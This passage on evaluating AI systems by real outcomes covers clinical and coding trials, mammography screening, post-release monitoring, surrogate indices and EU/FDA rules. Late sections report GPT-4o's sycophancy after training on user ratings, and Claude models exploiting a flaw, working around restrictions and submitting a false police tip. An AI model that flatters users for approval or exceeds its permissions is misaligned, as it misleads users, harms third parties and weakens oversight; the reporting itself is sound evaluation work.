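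The adjusted figure is the better guide because it accounts for where patients were treated, but it depends on the statistical model. When Agweyu and colleagues also adjusted for characteristics such as patients' age and diagnosis, the odds ratio was 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03. A trial with balanced groups needs less adjustment. In the 2025 study, Penda had split the clinicians evenly within each clinic, and adjustment barely changed the reduction in treatment errors, which was 12.7% before and 12.2% after.

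### What a 2% failure rate leaves open

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool prevented only a quarter of failures, a trial of this size would have about a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result, allowing for the design effect. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 32,000 patients in total, which is the 10,800 per group calculated earlier for a benefit of this size, increased by half for the design effect.

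Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer failures to one more. If that estimate held across all of Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures annually. The language model costs four cents per patient, which would be about $8 per failure prevented, before staff time and other costs. The results are therefore consistent with a benefit well worth having, but also with no benefit.

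Deaths and hospital admissions are even rarer, so a trial would need more than 100,000 patients, as noted earlier, to detect a modest difference in them.

Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may produce only small changes in patients' outcomes.

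The 2025 study shows how small those changes could be. The physicians' ratings imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. But only about 4% of patients said they weren't feeling better eight days later, so most of the errors evidently did no harm that patients noticed by then. If an error doubled a patient's risk of not feeling better, the tool would reduce the share of patients not feeling better from 4.3% to about 4.1%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 160,000 patients per group, so the study would be far too small to show the benefit to patients even if the physicians were right about every error.

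### Developers who thought they were faster

Time is easier to study because it can be measured on every task. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers list real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

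Tasks took developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers were nevertheless fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

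Screen recordings show that developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information when they could use AI. They spent more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

The raw difference in time was 34%, larger than the adjusted 19%, because the coin tosses happened to assign slightly harder tasks to AI. The researchers could correct for this because the developers had estimated each task's length before the toss. Unlike in Kenya, the raw and adjusted differences are in the same direction.

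Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines might have reported a large gain instead of a slowdown. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing the tasks in advance and measuring how long each one took. The developers reported their own times and knew whether they were using AI, which could have biased the results. But they believed that AI helped, so any bias would probably have made work with AI look faster.

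The slowdown applies to experienced people working on large projects they knew well, with tools that are now old. Even those tools could have saved time on a new project or in unfamiliar code.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second study in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
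|---|---|---|
| Original study (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, newly recruited (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The follow-up suggests that AI was now saving time, although both intervals include no effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

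Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. Using it on all ten would reduce the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving. Randomisation doesn't correct for this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks in the trial.

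Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI. This is a more serious problem because the completed tasks in the two groups may no longer be comparable. If developers abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, working without AI looks faster than it is. Task times were also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

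METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates, but can't determine how much larger. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop people from choosing tasks on this basis. But the developers keenest on AI might refuse to join, because they could have to work without it for the whole study.

Another solution is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since nobody had to give up AI or choose the task, this design avoids most of the problems of the earlier one. However,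 it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI, and one task can't represent a researcher's whole job.

### Chatbots and the public

In a trial by Bean and colleagues, people used chatbots to assess invented medical scenarios. The models chose the right course of action 56% of the time when they worked alone, but people who used them did so less than 45% of the time. People in the comparison group, who used their usual sources, did about equally badly, so the chatbots had failed to help with the decision but had not done harm. Without that group, readers could not have told whether the chatbots had made people's decisions worse.

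Individual conversations could also mislead a reviewer. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A chatbot correctly advised one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A reviewer who read only the first conversation would have approved the advice.

### Cancers found between screenings

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to AI-supported reading. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

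Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detection rates from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Screening failed to find these cancers in time, and they tend to be more aggressive.

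There were 82 interval cancers with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to test whether AI was non-inferior, meaning no more than 20% worse. AI met this standard because the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20. Testing non-inferiority was sensible because AI that saves so much work could be worth using even if it finds cancers no better. But the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

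Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference. Together with the number of interval cancers, these percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening might have found some of the other 65, though finding them earlier could still help. Others might never have caused harm, and chance could account for part of the difference.

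Sensitivity can't distinguish between these possibilities. Even if both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. There were fewer large and aggressive interval cancers with AI, which is encouraging, but those comparisons were only descriptive. The false-positive rate did not rise, so screening with AI found the extra cancers without recalling more healthy women.

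The Kenyan trial's upper limit, 1.08, was even lower than the Swedish trial's, so it would have met a 20% non-inferiority margin. But Agweyu and colleagues had not set such a margin beforehand, and choosing one after seeing the result would make the test too easy to pass. They also warn against treating the lack of a difference in rare serious events as proof of equal safety.

### When judgements and outcomes agreed

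| Trial | Judgement or earlier test | Outcome | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, 2025 | Physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% of patients not feeling better, against 4.3% | Too uncertain to tell |
| AI Consult, 2026 | Experts rated diagnoses, plans and notes higher | Odds of treatment failure 23% lower (from 45% lower to 8% higher) | Too uncertain to tell |
| Developers, early 2025 | Developers believed AI saved 20% of their time | Tasks took 19% longer | Opposite |
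| Chatbots for the public | Models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases | Users did so less often than the comparison group | Opposite |
| Mammography | Screening found 29% more cancers | 12% fewer interval cancers (from 35% fewer to 18% more) | Same direction, but uncertain |

The two clear disagreements came from trials in which every completed task or scenario produced useful data, such as a time or an answer. In the medical trials, only a small share of patients had the outcome being counted, so the range of possible effects was wide even with thousands of patients.

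The judgements also differed in how much of the process they covered. The chatbot's score came from a test without users, so it couldn't reflect how people would use the advice. The physicians in Kenya rated visits after clinicians had accepted or ignored the tool's suggestions. Their ratings are therefore better evidence of a benefit than a high score for the suggestions alone, although they don't show how much patients gained. All the clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey in 2025 said that it improved their care, but the developers misjudged their own speed, so the clinicians' answers deserve less weight than the blinded ratings.

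Measuring a more common outcome can sometimes give a clearer result from the same patients. In the 2026 trial, average spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI (interval $0.04 to $0.25), after adjusting for clinic and clinician. That saving is larger than the $0.04 the model cost. The researchers compared spending on several types of medicine after the trial, so another trial should check this result. Cheaper prescriptions are good for patients only if the treatment works as well, and checking that still requires tracking patients' health.

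## Tracking outcomes after release

A trial tests one version of an AI system for a limited time, and developers often change the system soon afterwards. To find out whether it still works, they can record its outputs in everyday use and link each one to what happened later. They can also use these records to check how well the automated judge and the reviewers predicted the results.

### Linking scores to results

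Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to draft replies to customers. It could check its automated judge like this:

1. Software saves each reply under a unique number, along with the customer's question and the versions of the system and the judge.
2. The record also includes the judge's score, any reviewer's verdict, and whether staff sent the reply as written, edited it or discarded it.
3. Staff add the later result under the same number, here whether the customer still had the problem.
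4. The insurer waits a set time, such as 30 days, before counting a reply as a success or a failure.
5. It compares the scores and verdicts with the results, then revises the rubric, the threshold for review or the judge itself. It then tests the revision on later replies.

The record has to include what staff did with the AI's draft, because the outcome reflects the reply the customer received. If someone rewrote the draft, the customer's satisfaction is not evidence that the draft was good.

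The wait between a reply and the check for failure must be the same for every version. Suppose 10% of replies fail within 30 days, but only half of those failures are discovered in the first week. A version released a week ago will seem to fail 5% of the time, compared with 10% for the old one, even if the two are equally good.

The table shows possible results for 4,000 replies that went out without review.

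| Judge's score | Replies | Problem remained after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 500 | 60 (12%) |
| 7–8 | 1,500 | 90 (6%) |
| 9–10 | 2,000 | 120 (6%) |

If the insurer had planned to review every reply that scored below 9, it could lower the threshold to 7, because replies scoring 7 or 8 fail no more often than those with top marks. Someone should also read the 120 top-scoring replies that failed. If many of them refer customers to a form that no longer exists, the rubric needs a new item.

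As with any surrogate, these figures don't show that raising a reply's score would make it more likely to succeed. To find that out, the insurer has to change the replies and compare the results.

### Near and distant signals

Developers rarely wait for final outcomes, because users produce earlier signals at almost no cost.

| Signal | Usual delay | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
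| Clicks and ratings | Seconds | A thumbs-up | People reward answers that please them, and most never rate anything |
| Acceptance or editing | Minutes to days | A programmer keeps the suggested code | People accept work they haven't checked, or edit only its style |
| Reversals and complaints | Days to months | A manager overturns a refusal | Many people never notice the mistake or don't complain |
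| Final outcomes | Weeks to years | A patient recovers | Other causes affect the result, and a newer system may have replaced the one that produced it |

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Correcting one digit in a dose matters more than rewriting a whole paragraph for tone.

### Live A/B tests

An A/B test is a randomised trial inside a working product. Software randomly assigns each user to the old version (A) or the new one (B), keeps them on it throughout the test, and compares what the two groups do. The groups use the product at the same time, so a holiday or a news event affects both.

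Suppose 10,000 people use each version. The share who give a thumbs-up rises from 70% with the old version to 72% with the new one, and the share who complain rises from 0.5% to 0.6%. The 95% interval for the rise in approval runs from 0.7 to 3.3 points, so the new version is almost certainly more popular. The interval for complaints runs from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so complaints may have fallen slightly or risen by more than half. The result is clearer for approval because thumbs-up are the most common signal, but they are also the furthest from what matters.

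*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, notes that early and late effects often differ substantially, which is another weakness of short tests. Users may try a feature because it is new, tire of it later, or click on something that disappoints them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened first in a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and then in a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

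Before the release, the automated evaluations had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test with a small number of users, using measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

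By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI later traced the fault partly to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users were in effect the judge that the model was trained to please. The A/B test was a poor check for this problem because a model that has learned to win approval tends to do well in a test that measures approval.

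An immediate rating is a proxy that records what someone thinks of an answer before they have acted on it. A person who asks whether to quit their job may give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic "yes", then find six months later that it was bad advice.

The expert testers were right to be uneasy, but one case can't show how much weight to give such doubts. Neither account includes how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. For example, if one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the others, an update they object to has a 31% chance of being bad. That may not be enough to cancel a release, but it is a good reason to delay it and write a test for their concern.

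OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try updates early. It also committed to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should be a better guide than a rating given within seconds, but it is still a proxy, since people can stay satisfied with an adviser who flatters them.

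### Outcomes of rejected outputs

Releasing the update let OpenAI see how people responded to it. When reviewers reject an output, nobody uses it, so nobody learns whether it would have worked. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge has released them.

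Suppose the insurer's staff send 800 of 1,000 drafts and discard 200, and 40 of the 800 fail. The system's failure rate across all 1,000 drafts could be anywhere from 4%, if every discarded draft would have worked, to 24%, if every one would have failed. The results from the 800 don't show where in that range the rate falls, or whether staff were right to discard the other 200.

Retraining on accepted cases can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives an invented example in which a model accepts only cases that succeed. Every result the model receives then supports its current rule, so further training pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed.

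*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from those that never arise after a rejection. If a doctor dismisses an AI system's warning of cancer, later records may still show whether the patient had it. But if an insurer never sends a reply, the customer has nothing to react to, so there is no reaction to look up.

When outcomes are hidden, evaluators can run a system in shadow mode, recording its outputs without showing them to anyone. Penda did this with the alerts for clinicians in the comparison group of its first study. Evaluators can then check whether a warning was correct, but not whether people would have acted on it.

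Another option is to predict the missing results from similar outputs that people did use, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) proposes. But *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the person deciding may know things that are not in the records. If an employee discarded a draft because the customer sounded distressed on the phone, predicting its result from similar-looking drafts would give the wrong answer. Prediction also needs some accepted outputs of every kind, so it would not work for replies about bereavement if staff always discard them.

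De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using experts' decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. Where experts consistently reject a kind of case, the developer treats their decision as the outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this method in simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are available only for cases that staff decide to investigate. The method performed best in every simulation except the kind in which it was known to fail. It may be useful for training a model, but an evaluator can't use it to check whether the experts are right, because it assumes that they are.

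Differences between reviewers can provide evidence about how discarded drafts would have performed. Suppose the insurer assigns drafts to two reviewers at random. The strict one sends 700 of 1,000, of which 21 fail, and the lenient one sends 900 of 1,000, of which 54 fail. If the lenient reviewer would send everything the strict one would, the extra 200 drafts contain about 33 failures, so about five in six of the drafts that only the strict reviewer would discard would have worked. This method doesn't require anyone to send a reply they think is wrong, but it can't show how the drafts that both reviewers discard would have performed.

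The most direct remedy is to use a random sample of the rejected outputs. If the insurer sent a random 50 of its 200 discarded drafts and 20 failed, it could estimate that about 80 of the 200 would have failed, with a 95% interval of about 53 to 110. Having experts review a random sample would be safer, but it would produce more verdicts rather than outcomes.

Sending rejected outputs means giving people something that a reviewer believes is wrong. This may be acceptable for a clumsy but harmless reply that staff can quickly correct, but not for a dose that a pharmacist considers dangerous, however useful the data would be. Between these extremes, evaluators can limit the experiment to borderline cases where qualified reviewers disagree, get consent from the people affected, and set a rule for when to stop. The results will then apply only to those cases.

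### Predicting a late outcome from early signals

Even when people use an output, its final outcome may take years to appear. In 2019, the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index, which combines several early signals to predict the final outcome.

Suppose the developer of an AI tutor wants to know whether a new version helps students pass an exam a year later. It first uses records of past students to estimate

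μ(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*],

where *Y* is the exam result, *S* is the set of early signals and *X* is what the developer knew about each student beforehand. It then runs a one-month A/B test and calculates μ for every student. The estimated effect on the exam is the average μ with the new version minus the average μ with the old one.

Suppose that in the past records, each extra hour of practice in the first month predicts a pass rate 1 percentage point higher, and each extra 10 points on a quiz at the end of the month predicts a pass rate 4 percentage points higher. The new version increases practice by two hours but lowers quiz scores by 10 points. Its estimated effect on the pass rate is 2 − 4 = −2 percentage points, so the developer should not release it. A developer who looked only at practice time would have released it by mistake.

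*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method:

- The comparison in the A/B test is fair, which random assignment takes care of.
- Once the early signals and the students' backgrounds are known, the version they used gives no further information about the exam result. This is Prentice's condition for a surrogate endpoint.
- The early signals predict the result in the new test as they did in the past records.

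Prentice's condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the new tutor gives such generous hints that students score higher on quizzes without learning more. Among students with the same practice time and quiz score, those who used the new tutor would be less likely to pass, so the index would overrate the tutor. An index built from ratings and visits could have overrated the sycophantic GPT-4o for the same reason.

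Adding more early signals makes it less likely that an effect bypasses them all, but it may not remove hidden factors that affect both the signals and the outcome. For example, motivated students practise more and are more likely to pass anyway, so past records exaggerate how much an hour of practice helps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such factors can make a change look better than it is, and that early engagement can rise while long-term retention falls.

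The method has nevertheless done well in some commercial tests. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of how to choose which customers to target, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach. The Netflix study concluded that running more and shorter tests was probably worth the loss of reliability.

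These companies had long records of similar changes. A new AI model can change people's behaviour in ways that no past record covers, so a developer should keep tracking some users and compare the prediction with what happens. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, some developers also use the term loosely, applying it to a single early effect multiplied by a conversion factor, a method that is much more likely to give misleading results.

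### Harm that nobody reports

A surrogate index predicts an outcome that someone has already decided to measure. People discover other effects late because they weren't looking for them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions.

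In one case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. The site had marked it as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to CBS News, Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the tip.

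This happened in a test, but the lesson also applies to monitoring released products. A count of complaints would have stayed at zero for 81 days because the people affected didn't know there was anything to complain about. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, which seems right for a tip that ended up in a spam folder. A more plausible tip might have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on someone.

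To find such cases, a developer has to search its records of what the system did, and repeat the search when it learns of a new kind of problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January incident that the company found only in August because its first scan had missed the relevant records.

### What regulators require

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services, to monitor them after release. Under Article 72, providers must have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies with the Act. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus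 on AI* (2026) contains the current text, including changes made in July 2026.

Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it or probably did. The table gives the maximum time allowed, counted from when the provider (or, in some cases, the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
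| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The July amendments postponed the main obligations on high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the obligations for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and education, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The obligations for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to a European Parliament summary.

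The starting date for monitoring and incident reports is less clear. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, lists these duties as in force since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and monitoring is meant to check compliance with standards that don't apply yet. A provider with a system already on the market should get legal advice before assuming it can wait.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule requiring a monitoring plan for every AI-enabled medical device. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports the agency's draft guidance that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", but such guidance is not binding. Under the ordinary rules for medical devices, manufacturers must still report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The FDA can also order follow-up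 studies of particular devices.

Manufacturers who expect to update a device can submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorises it, they can make the listed changes without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the plan includes performance requirements for those changes.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but Mondaq notes that the request set no new expectations. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists frameworks for measuring this performance among the agency's 2026 priorities and says they are still to come. It also reports that the FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. That makes the clinician's review the main safeguard for those tools, so hospitals that use them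 have more reason to track what happens to patients.

Neither the EU's monitoring duty nor the FDA's draft guidance requires evidence that people do better with a system than without it, so a provider could report every serious incident on time and still not know whether its product helps.
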